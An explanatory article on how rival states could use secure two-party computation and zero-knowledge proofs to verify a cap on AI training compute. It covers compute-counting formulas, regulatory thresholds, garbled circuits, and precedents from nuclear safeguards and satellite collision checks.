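# Secure two-party computation for verifying a training-compute cap between rival states

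## The compute cap, the secrecy problem and the basic ideas of secure computation

Secure two-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute an answer from their secret inputs while learning nothing but the answer. Cryptographers have worked on it since the early 1980s. A training-compute cap, a much newer idea from AI policy, is an agreed upper limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI system. Two rival states that accepted such a cap would each want proof that the other was complying, but each would have reasons not to open its own records. Whether the cryptography can help them depends on what they would count, what they would hide, and what cryptographers mean by "secure".

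### Counting training compute

In this field, "compute" means computing power. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. During training, the model, a neural network, adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) by processing large amounts of data. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. Totals run to 25 digits and more, so people write them as powers of ten, and each step up in the exponent is a tenfold increase.

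The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain to developers how to comply with the EU's AI Act, give two ways of reaching the total. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips reach. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. The European Commission gives the example of an image model that needed 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. That is 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds, which at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 50% utilisation comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

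The other method estimates training compute from the model instead of the machines. For a large language model of the standard dense design, training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate the corrections to the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train.

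The two methods should agree, so each can be used to check the other, but they expose different secrets. The hardware formula requires the size and speed of a state's data centres, and the model formula requires the dimensions of the model.

Deciding what belongs in the total is harder than the multiplication. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data that is later discarded, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100. It leaves out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs were used to train the new one. These choices are sensible for a regulator, but between rivals the exclusion of parent models would leave a gap, because a state could train one model just under the cap, use its outputs to train a second, and never add the two runs together.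 The guidelines also count all operations equally, whatever the number format, but current chips perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Anyone who estimates the total from chip-hours therefore has to know which format the run used, or the estimate could be off by a factor of two.

Measurement error is another problem. The Commission accepts any estimate that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Suppose two states adopted the same tolerance and used the estimate to produce a compliance bit, a single yes or no on whether training compute is within the cap. A reported figure would guarantee compliance only if it were below about 77% of the cap (1 ÷ 1.3), and would guarantee a breach only if it were above about 143% (1 ÷ 0.7). Between those thresholds, the bit could be wrong. A treaty would need tighter measurement or a reporting line set below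 the real limit.

### Why compute, and where the lines are

The case for regulating AI through compute is that the general performance of models improves predictably with the compute spent on them, and that compute, unlike the other inputs, is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Large-scale training, by contrast, often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and a handful of companies control key steps in making those chips. They also write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That may be true for a company dealing with its own regulator, but between hostile governments the problem is verification.

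Compute is a rough measure of capability. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy", though the best available for now. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run, but probably more across its whole development, including experiments. A cap on final runs would have missed any such increase in the total.

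Laws and proposals have drawn lines at every power of ten from 10²² to 10²⁶.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | What crossing it means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Training needs approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | One of the signs that a model is "general-purpose" | In force |
| 10²⁴ | Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Prohibition | Proposal |
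| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities", hence extra duties | In force |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of October 2023 | Duty to report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |

The thresholds in the EU and US rows trigger paperwork and duties but don't forbid anything. A developer above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model poses none, as the post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. The EU also relies on developers' own estimates, which is workable because the Commission can demand documents and, since August 2026, impose fines. Rival states have no such authority over each other.

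*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement with a compute cap. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make the ban checkable, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and prohibit clusters larger than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

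A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low compared with what companies already use. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of published models, puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, and by around mid-2025 it had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April that tens more would pass the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to moving it. The largest training run with an Epoch AI estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 500 times the level of the proposed ban. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

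Grok 4 has probably lost its place at the top, but no compute total has been published for its replacement. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive confirmed that the chips were from its Grace Blackwell generation, in a post covered in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Two of the four factors in the hardware formula, N and H, are therefore more or less public, but the length of the run and the utilisation are not. If 100,000 chips can each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 60-day run at 30% utilisation gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a 150-day run at 50% gives 1.6 × 10²⁷. These durations and utilisation rates are guesses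 chosen to show that outsiders can be unsure of the total by a factor of four even when a company has announced its site, supplier and chip count.

### What each state would want to hide

A government asked to prove compliance would have more to protect than a company would. The number of chips it owns shows how much it could train if it left the agreement and, if it is under export controls, how well those controls are working. A rival could use the locations of its data centres to choose targets, and its model designs are worth copying. Its training data may include intelligence material or data it had no right to use. Dated usage logs would reveal the pace of its work, including roughly when to expect its next model. Sastry and colleagues count the leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the main risks of governing AI through compute, and recommend research into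 privacy-preserving methods as a safeguard.

Outsiders can already estimate some of this information for American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers from power disclosures, financial filings and analysis of data centres. It puts Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.58 million H100 chips, with a 90% range from 1.0 to 2.5 million. When a developer publishes nothing about a training run, Epoch AI can also infer the compute from the model's scores on standard tests, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

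Outside observation of this quality would probably expose a run at ten times the cap. It would not show whether a run came to 0.8 or 1.5 times the cap, and at fivefold annual growth a factor of two equals about five months of progress. A treaty would need outside observation most for models that a state trains in secret and never releases, but it works worst on these because they have no public test scores. Verification therefore needs a method between a rough outside estimate and a full inspection of the state's records.

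### The millionaires and the go-between

Secure computation grew out of a puzzle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal how much he has. They could each tell a friend they both trust, who would then name the richer one. Yao showed that they can get the same result without the friend, just by exchanging messages. Later work, including his garbled circuits (encrypted versions of a logic circuit), extended this from comparing two numbers to any function that a computer can evaluate.

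Checking a compute cap seems closely related to the millionaires' puzzle. Each state has a secret number, the compute of its largest training run, and the question is whether that number exceeds a limit. The limit is public, so the comparison is simpler than in the puzzle.

*Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) sets out the modern definition of security, which compares a real protocol with an ideal world where an incorruptible go-between takes both inputs, computes the function and gives each party its output. The real protocol, which has no go-between, is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than in the ideal world. More exactly, for every attack on the real protocol there must be an attack in the ideal world that leaves the inputs and outputs of both sides looking essentially the same. In the ideal world, an attacker can only choose which number to hand over. A secure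 protocol therefore keeps inputs private, computes the answer correctly and prevents either side from picking its input after seeing the other's.

Negotiators can apply this definition without following the mathematics by asking whether they would be content if a perfectly honest clerk did the job. There are two limits to what this guarantees. First, the clerk cannot tell whether the numbers are true. In Lindell's example, two colleagues compare salaries, and nothing stops one of them from entering the highest figure possible and then following the protocol exactly. A state could just as easily enter a low figure. Second, the clerk cannot stop people from drawing conclusions from the answer. Two colleagues who learn their average salary can each work out what the other earns. A compliance bit reveals far less than an average, but only if the limit stays fixed. If the states repeated the computation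 on the same records, choosing each new limit to halve the remaining range, ten rounds would narrow the secret total to about a thousandth of its original range.

Protocols also differ in the kind of misconduct they withstand. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows every instruction but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages, departing from the protocol or stopping halfway. Lindell also describes an intermediate case, the covert party, which cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Protocols for this case catch cheating with a set probability, and the threat of a penalty deters it. Rival states should plan for malicious parties, though the covert model may describe many governments fairly well if getting caught would have consequences for them.

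Nearly every proposal uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment is a published value that hides a secret but prevents its owner from changing it later. A state might commit to its usage logs every month, long before anyone asks about them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With both tools, a state could prove that the total compute recorded in its committed logs is below the cap without revealing the logs.

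*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) separates the remaining guarantees by how much an attacker can gain from an abort, which means stopping the protocol before it is complete. Under security with abort, the usual standard for two parties, a cheater can take its own output and then prevent the other side from getting one, though it never learns more than that output. In the clerk's terms, the clerk gives the cheater its answer first and then asks it whether the other party may have one too. Under complete fairness, a party can still quit, but only before it has learned anything, so if either side gets the answer, both do. Full security is stronger still, because no one can stop an honest party from receiving its output. When most participants are honest, known techniques can raise security with abort to these stronger levels. Two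 parties, one of whom may be cheating, do not have an honest majority, and complete fairness is then impossible for some functions.

### The question and four answers to it

Suppose two states have agreed on a cap of C operations for any one AI system, and each holds secret records of its largest training run. Can they carry out a protocol, without a go-between, that gives each a correct bit showing whether the other complied and reveals nothing else? If one state reads its answer and quits, what has the other lost, and how can it respond? Nobody appears to have published a complete protocol for this purpose. The components are spread across the literatures on cryptography, chip security and arms control, and people reach different answers depending on which components they start from.

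Supporters of joint computation would have the states enter their secret totals into a two-party protocol and accept the output bits. Supporters of separate proofs point out that each bit depends on only one state's records, so each state could prove its own compliance in zero knowledge, with no joint computation for the other to abort. Supporters of physical measurement reply that a proof is only as reliable as the numbers it uses, and would put the effort into meters, inspections and a computer that both sides guard. Others take the political view that governments lack the will to accept verification and act on its results, and that no protocol can supply it.

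## The case for joint computation on secret totals

Joint computation would give each state at most one new fact about the other. State A enters x, the compute of its largest training run, and state B enters y. The cap C is public. The protocol then calculates

f(x, y) = 1 if x ≤ C and y ≤ C, and 0 otherwise

and gives both states the result.

| A's total | B's total | Output | What A learns about B | What B learns about A |
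|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within cap | Within cap | 1 | B complied | A complied |
| Within cap | Over cap | 0 | B broke the cap | Nothing |
| Over cap | Within cap | 0 | Nothing | A broke the cap |
| Over cap | Over cap | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

A state can learn the other's compliance bit from the output only if it enters a total within the cap, because entering a total over the cap makes the output 0 whatever the other state has done. If the two simply swapped yes-or-no answers, a violator would learn whether its rival was staying within the cap, which is useful to know in a race. However, a violator that enters a false low total learns as much as an honest state, so the protection works only if something outside the protocol ties each entry to real records.

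Because the cap is public, each state could compare its own total with the cap at home and enter only the one-bit result, which would reduce the joint computation to one logic gate. If nobody checks the inputs, this works just as well as entering whole totals. The states would enter whole totals because, once a state has committed to its usage logs or a meter has signed them, the protocol can work on those same numbers, which makes the longer computation worthwhile.

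The best argument for computing jointly is that each government also has secrets about the other. B may have an intelligence estimate of how many chips A has bought, and may be unable to show it without exposing a source. A joint computation could compare A's itemised records with B's estimate and reveal only whether they conflict. A proof that A prepares alone cannot draw on evidence that A is not allowed to see. *Garbled circuits for enabling privacy preserving safeguards* (Negus, Slaybaugh and Farley, 2020) suggests a similar use in nuclear inspection, where the method could find inconsistencies between two independently collected sets of records. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) describes a precedent in taxation. Developers in Estonia built a system to find mismatches between companies' declared sales and purchases without revealing their accounts, though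 the country did not adopt it. Between rivals, the result itself would leak some information, because A would learn from a reported conflict that B's spies had found a discrepancy.

### Inside a garbled circuit

The standard way to run such a computation between two parties is Yao's garbled circuit. The states first write the function as a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 only if exactly one is. Together, these gates can compute any function on fixed-length inputs. One state, say A, then encrypts the circuit, and the other evaluates it.

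A first gives every wire in the circuit for f two random strings, called labels, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Only A knows which label stands for which value. The last gate's first input wire carries "A is within the cap" and has labels a₀ and a₁. Its second input wire carries "B is within the cap" and has labels b₀ and b₁. Its output wire carries the answer and has labels z₀ and z₁.

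Next, A encrypts the gate's truth table. For each combination of inputs, it encrypts the label of the correct output, using the two input labels as keys.

| First input | Second input | Output | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | z₀, locked with a₀ and b₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | z₀, locked with a₀ and b₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | z₀, locked with a₁ and b₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | z₁, locked with a₁ and b₁ |

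A keeps only the encrypted entries and shuffles them so that their order reveals nothing. It does the same for every gate, then sends B all the tables and the labels for the bits of A's total x. B sees these labels as random strings, so it can't tell whether any of them means 0 or 1.

B also needs the labels for the bits of y. If B tells A which labels it needs, A learns y. If A sends both labels for each bit, B can run the circuit repeatedly on made-up totals, and a violator could enter a low number and read off A's compliance bit. Oblivious transfer lets B fetch only one label from each pair without A finding out which.

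One standard construction dates from the late 1980s. It uses a kind of arithmetic in which anyone can raise a number g to a power, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the power. The two states agree on g and on a second number c, chosen so that neither knows which power of g it is. The transfer then takes three steps:

1. B wants the label for its bit s, which is 0 or 1. It picks a secret number k and makes two keys, P_s = gᵏ and P_(1−s) = c ÷ gᵏ. It sends A the key P₀.
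2. A works out P₁ = c ÷ P₀. It encrypts the label for 0 under P₀ and the label for 1 under P₁, and sends both.
3. B opens the label under P_s, because it knows k. It can't open the other one. To do so it would need to know the power of g behind both keys, and adding the two powers would give it the power behind c.

The P₀ that A receives looks random whichever bit B has, so A learns nothing about y. The states repeat the transfer for every bit of B's total.

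B now has one label for every input wire and works through the circuit gate by gate. At each gate, B's two labels open exactly one of the four entries, which contains the label for the next wire. Suppose A complied and B did not. At the last gate, B holds a₁ and b₀, which open only the entry containing z₀. B doesn't yet know that this label means 0, or that two of the entries it couldn't open contain the same label. To decode the result, B can send the label back to A, or A can tell B what the two output labels stand for. Either way, one of them learns the answer first, which makes an abort tempting.

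### Protection against a cheating partner

The procedure so far relies on A to encrypt the right circuit. A malicious A could encrypt a different one, for example a circuit that outputs the leading digit of y, and B couldn't tell the difference because it would see only random strings. A could also corrupt a single entry in one table. B would then hit an error and stop only if the secret values on those wires led to the corrupted entry, so A could learn whether they did by seeing whether B stops.

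In an older remedy, A prepares many copies of the circuit and B opens a random selection to check them. In the newer one, authenticated garbling, the two states build a single circuit together. They give each wire a random mask bit, which is the XOR of a bit that A holds and a bit that B holds, so neither state knows the mask. B uses masked values to determine which entry to open in each table. Because A doesn't know the masks, it can't tell which entry corresponds to which true value, so an error at a corrupted entry reveals nothing about y. Each half of a mask has an authentication tag that its holder can't forge, and B uses the tags to check every entry it opens. A cheater can still make the protocol stop, but it can't use the stop to learn about B's total, and it has only a negligible chance of changing the answer without B noticing.

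### What the computation would cost

Nobody appears to have published a circuit for this check, but standard components give a good estimate of its size. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is an 87-bit number. The usual circuit for comparing two numbers needs one AND gate per bit plus some XOR gates, so two comparisons and a final AND gate take 87 + 87 + 1 = 175 AND gates.

XOR gates need no tables. A can choose the labels so that the two on each wire always differ by the same secret string, and B then gets an XOR gate's output label by combining the two labels it already holds. Each AND gate does need a table, which in its plain form has four entries. *Privacy-Preserving Computation for Nuclear Safeguards* (Negus 2021) describes software, developed for a doctoral dissertation, in which each label and table entry is 128 bits, or 16 bytes, so a plain table takes 64 bytes. A later technique, known as half-gates,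 needs only two entries, or 32 bytes. With half-gates, the tables for the whole check take 175 × 32 = 5,600 bytes, about as much data as two pages of plain text. The input labels and oblivious transfers might add another ten kilobytes.

In practice the states would want numbers slightly longer than 87 bits. The largest 87-bit number is about 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is too small for a run the size of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100 bits the circuit could handle totals up to about 10³⁰ and would need 201 AND gates, which take 6.4 kilobytes. Authenticated garbling adds a lot of preparatory traffic, but even a thousandfold increase would leave the total at a few megabytes.

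Running the training itself inside the protocol would be impractical. Ordinary long multiplication of two n-bit numbers takes about 2n² − n AND gates. That comes to 1,128 gates for 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant bits, and 231 for 16-bit ones, which have 11, before counting gates for exponents and rounding. At roughly 1,000 gates per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁹ gates and about 3 × 10³⁰ bytes of tables. Sending those tables over a link that carries a terabyte per second would take about 100 billion years.

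Protocols designed for machine learning are much faster, because they work on whole numbers instead of single bits. Garfinkel wrote, probably in 2017, that training a deep-learning system with the most efficient of these protocols was about a thousand times slower than normal. At that rate, a 60-day training run would take about 164 years. Joint computation can therefore process records of training but not the training itself.

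### Tests in nuclear inspection and arms control

The closest thing to a trial comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors want more data than countries have agreed to share. Negus and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested whether an inspector could find suspicious events in a data stream without seeing the data.

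Their program cuts a recording into short overlapping stretches, measures the distance between every pair, and picks out the stretch least like the rest. They tested it on a 60-second heart trace, averaged down to 1,000 data points, that contained one visibly abnormal beat. A garbled circuit of 30,953 gates calculated the distance for each pair, and an XOR optimization removed the need for encryption in 48% of those gates. The program found the abnormal beat after comparing nearly 100,000 pairs, which took about two days on a standard laptop.

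Two days for a minute of data is far too slow for routine monitoring, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result is more encouraging for a compute cap. The program processed roughly 1.6 billion non-free gates, or about 9,000 a second, even though its developers put readable code ahead of speed. At that rate, the 175 gates of the compliance check would take about a fiftieth of a second. The heart trace was a stand-in for nuclear data, but Negus's dissertation later used nearly two months of radiation readings from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, taken by detectors along the roads between a reactor and a radiochemical plant. Garbled circuits identified transfers of nuclear material without revealing the readings to the analyst.

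Sandia has since applied related methods to counting warheads. Past arms control agreements counted them in fairly simple ways, and a more sophisticated analysis could expose a country's weapon secrets to the other side's inspectors. One way to prevent that is an information barrier, typically custom hardware that measures a secret object and shows only a permitted result. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that measures a mock warhead and encrypts the data, so that inspectors can analyse it when and where they choose without learning the host's secrets. A compute treaty could separate recording from checking in the same way, because training runs last for months and a question about one may come up long after it has finished.

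### Comparing secret stockpiles

ExTRUST, a system for reducing stockpiles of software exploits, is the design that makes the most allowance for hostile governments. Exploits are methods of breaking into computers through undisclosed flaws. If two states secretly hold the same exploit, it is worth less to both, and each might prefer to have the flaw fixed. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn et al., 2023) proposes that states compare their stockpiles in a joint computation that reveals to each state only which of its own exploits another participant also holds. The paper assumes that all but one of the participants may be malicious. It also rules out using secure processors, since states would have to trust the countries that make the chips not to build in back doors.

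Their first prototype used a simpler approach, which had a flaw. States posted a hash of each exploit, a kind of digital fingerprint, to a shared ledger and looked for matches. But there are so few plausible descriptions of software flaws that a state could hash them all on its own machines and discover what the others held, without anyone noticing. A plain hash of a compute total would be even easier to crack, because a rival could try every plausible number. (A proper commitment avoids this by mixing in a long random string.) Joint computation prevents states from testing guesses on their own, because the other states must take part in every comparison. The drawback is that no state can run a check by itself whenever it likes, an ability the designers had originally wanted to provide.

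Reinhold and colleagues timed a random circuit of about 48 million AND gates, the size they would need for five states with up to 500 exploits each. They used a protocol that is secure against malicious parties and ran it over a simulated long-distance network, which took 31 minutes. For two states with 1,000 exploits each, they estimate seven minutes. They consider this acceptable for a check that governments would run daily or weekly.

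At the same speed, about 26,000 AND gates a second, the two states could do much more than compare two totals. Suppose each state entered 10,000 log lines, each giving the chip-seconds used and the speed achieved, and the protocol multiplied the two figures on each line and added up the results. Multiplying two 40-bit numbers takes about 3,200 AND gates, so the whole calculation would need some 65 million gates and take about 42 minutes. The states could then tie the result to individual log entries instead of one number prepared in advance.

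### Satellites that might collide

Satellite operators have a problem similar to the two states'. They want to know whether their satellites are about to collide, but many treat the exact orbits as secret. Scientific American has reported that in 2010 DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked teams of cryptographers to develop joint computation for this purpose. The design of such a protocol is public, so each participant can write its own software instead of running anyone else's. Rival states would probably insist on writing their own too.

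*High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a way for two parties to jointly estimate a double integral to high precision, which is much harder than checking a cap. The method combines garbled circuits with another protocol, and it took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The main security proof covers semi-honest parties, and the method includes authentication codes to make cheating harder.

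A second line of work uses Sharemind, a system from the Estonian company Cybernetica. *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) showed that Sharemind could calculate satellite collision probabilities, and *Decade of Advancement* (Valdma and Veskus, 2025) describes a project, funded by the European Space Agency, to update Cybernetica's 2015 prototype. Sharemind is less suitable for two rivals, however. It divides the work among three servers and tolerates only one corrupt server, as Reinhold and colleagues note in their comparison of such systems. The United States and China, for example, would need a third operator that each trusted not to side with the other.

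The most recent tests ran on hardware that could fly on a satellite. In *The Final Security Frontier* (2026), Brandon, Stillman and colleagues completed a two-party collision-avoidance calculation in 7.38 seconds, assuming that both parties follow the protocol. They also had three satellites plan a joint inspection, which took 0.28 seconds under that assumption and 2.7 seconds with protection against malicious parties. A tenfold slowdown is substantial in orbit, but it would hardly matter for a treaty check that takes a fraction of a second. The researchers reserve the stronger protection for organisations that expect their partners to attack the protocol, as two rival states would.

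All of these are prototypes or feasibility studies. Joint computation has been used commercially since 2008, when, as Garfinkel recounts, more than a thousand bidders took part in a Danish sugar-beet auction without revealing their bids. But beet farmers had little reason to sabotage the auction, and no foreign intelligence service was trying to break it. The satellite and safeguards work shows that the calculation is practical, but offers much less evidence about how well the method would work between governments actively trying to defeat it.

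### A 2016 proposal to compare AI systems

The idea of using this kind of cryptography between AI rivals dates back to at least December 2016, when a participant in a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed on an online forum that two countries use it to find out whose AI was better without revealing anything else. The writer was probably Gwern, the pseudonymous author of Gwern.net, whose newsletter *November 2016 News* (2016) announced a trip to Oxford for the institute's workshop on AI safety and blockchain that month. The attribution is uncertain because Garfinkel's list of participants at a 2016 blockchain workshop there does not include the name.

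The proposal extends the millionaires' puzzle from wealth to AI skill. Each country encrypts its best AI system and gives it to the other, which runs it on a set of test problems using homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. To stop either side from preparing for the test, the countries generate the problems from two random numbers, one from each side, which both commit to in advance. They then compare the encrypted error scores and decrypt only the result, which shows which system did better. The proposal was meant to prevent the kind of misjudgement that drives arms races.

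The proposal also gives each country a reason to be honest, because a country learns something useful only by entering its best system. If it enters a deliberately weak one, it will probably hear that it is behind, which tells it nothing because it knew the system was weak. A country might still enter a weak system to make its rival overconfident, but it would risk provoking a war and lose the chance to learn where it stood.

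One reader objected that homomorphic encryption was so slow that an AI system might be obsolete by the end of its test. The author replied that governments would accept a 10-fold or even 100-fold increase in cost for something so important. Those multiples were optimistic for large systems, because Garfinkel's thousandfold figure applies to the faster methods of joint computation, and he says fully homomorphic encryption had far greater overheads. Another reader doubted that the tests would measure what makes an AI system useful in war.

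The more serious objection was that arms inspections verify limits and don't rank the parties. The reader argued that knowing only whose arsenal was better would not have been stabilising for the two superpowers during the Cold War. The author thought it would have been, and alluded to the "missile gap", the American fear of a Soviet lead in missiles. The reader answered that the side that learned it was behind would build weapons faster, and the side that learned it was ahead might strike while it still could.

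The both-comply function largely avoids this danger. If both states are within the cap, the output is 1, and neither learns which of them used more compute. If one has broken the cap, the other learns this but not by how much. That could still cause a crisis, but detecting violations is the purpose of a treaty, whereas the ranking would reveal which state used more compute even when both had complied.

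The cap, however, gives states less incentive to be honest than the 2016 scheme does. In that scheme, a country that understates its ability mostly deprives itself of information. Under the cap, a violator that understates its compute gets a clean result and also learns whether its rival complied, whereas a truthful violator gets only a 0 and an accusation. The 2016 argument for honest participation therefore does not apply to the cap, and a treaty would have to secure honest inputs by other means.

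Garfinkel, whose report grew out of a workshop at the same institute, makes the broader case for this kind of verification. Almost any agreement requires the parties to collect information, and inspectors usually learn more than whether the other side is complying. Inspections under chemical agreements put companies' trade secrets at risk, and the intrusiveness of inspections made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran harder to negotiate. If exposure would be harmful enough, governments may reject a treaty that would otherwise benefit both sides. Methods that reveal less could therefore make some agreements possible for the first time, and Garfinkel mentions agreements on AI among them.

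Garfinkel expected the more ambitious forms of such verification to need large advances in both AI and cryptography. A compute cap needs much less, because the circuit only has to compare two numbers. He also warned that it is much harder to prove that something does not exist anywhere in a country than to prove that it does. A state that enters the total for its "largest training run" is making the harder kind of claim, because the number is correct only if no larger run exists elsewhere.

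## The case for separate proofs by each state

The both-comply function checks two independent conditions, x ≤ C and y ≤ C. Because C is public, each state already knows everything it needs to prove its own condition. Supporters of separate proofs would have each state send the other a zero-knowledge proof that its total is at most C. The receiving state would check the proof on its own computers.

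The states wouldn't have to run any software together, and other members of a treaty could check the same proofs. Quitting also becomes easier to interpret, because if B never sends a proof, A knows without B's help that B has failed to show compliance. The drawback, as with swapping yes-or-no answers, is that a violator can learn that its rival complied and send nothing back.

### Proving that a committed log adds up

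The proof is easy for records that a state has already committed to. It can use the same arithmetic of powers as oblivious transfer, with two public numbers g and h chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. Suppose a training run lasts six months. Each month the state publishes a commitment gᵐ × hʳ, where m is the compute used that month and r is a fresh random number that hides m. Multiplying the commitments adds their exponents, so anyone can multiply all six to get a commitment to the run's total x without learning x. Dividing g^C by the result gives a commitment to C − x, the unused part of the allowance.

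The state now has to show that C − x isn't negative. For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, it commits separately to 87 binary digits, proves that each commitment hides a 0 or a 1, and lets the other state check that the digits combine to give C − x. If the state had broken the cap, C − x would be negative and would wrap around in this arithmetic to a number typically about 256 binary digits long, which 87 digits could not express. The whole proof is roughly ten kilobytes.

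This proves only that the log adds up to less than the cap, so a log that omits half the chips would also pass. A more ambitious version would prove facts about the training itself, so that the total comes from a calculation the other state can check.

### What proofs of AI computation cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts zero-knowledge proofs for AI by what they certify. Proofs of inference show that a committed model produced a given output. Proofs of training show that each update to a model followed from committed data and weights. A developer can combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for the whole run. Audit proofs certify some property of the training without covering every operation.

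A compute cap needs proofs of training, which are the hardest kind to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a time of about 15 minutes to prove each training step with Kaizen, a 2024 system tested on a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Liang, Guo and colleagues consider it impractical, with current techniques, to prove every step of training for a large language model.

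| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass of inference | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes |
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | VGG-11 image network | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on | 13 billion parameters | About 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A finished model's score on a test | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, for the main operations |

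Liang and colleagues' own system, zkLLMPoT, leaves the training steps out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. This is a strength for most purposes, but it makes the method nearly useless for verifying a cap, because a short run and a long run that reach the same score give the same result. A violator could also commit to a weaker model and truthfully prove that it was weak.

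Proofs of inference have improved faster. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes ZK-DeepSeek, whose proofs stay the same size however large the model is. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking a few random paths through the network instead of every operation. Their method reveals the values it checks, so it isn't zero-knowledge, and it doesn't cover training. They point out, however, that training can tolerate slower proofs because developers train a model far less often than they use it.

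None of this is ready for the largest models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference "Requires R&D" and finds that none of the four vendors it examined offers them as a product. Training fits the usual proof systems less well than inference does, because those systems work on whole numbers. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is less amenable to quantization, the conversion of a model's numbers to a simpler format.

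### Two earlier judgments

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early scheme for verifying rules on large training runs. He considered zero-knowledge proofs but concluded that they could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. Instead, he proposed that the two sides re-run selected segments of the training on a computer that both trust. He used cryptography only for smaller tasks, such as proving that two committed sets of weights are a certain distance apart.

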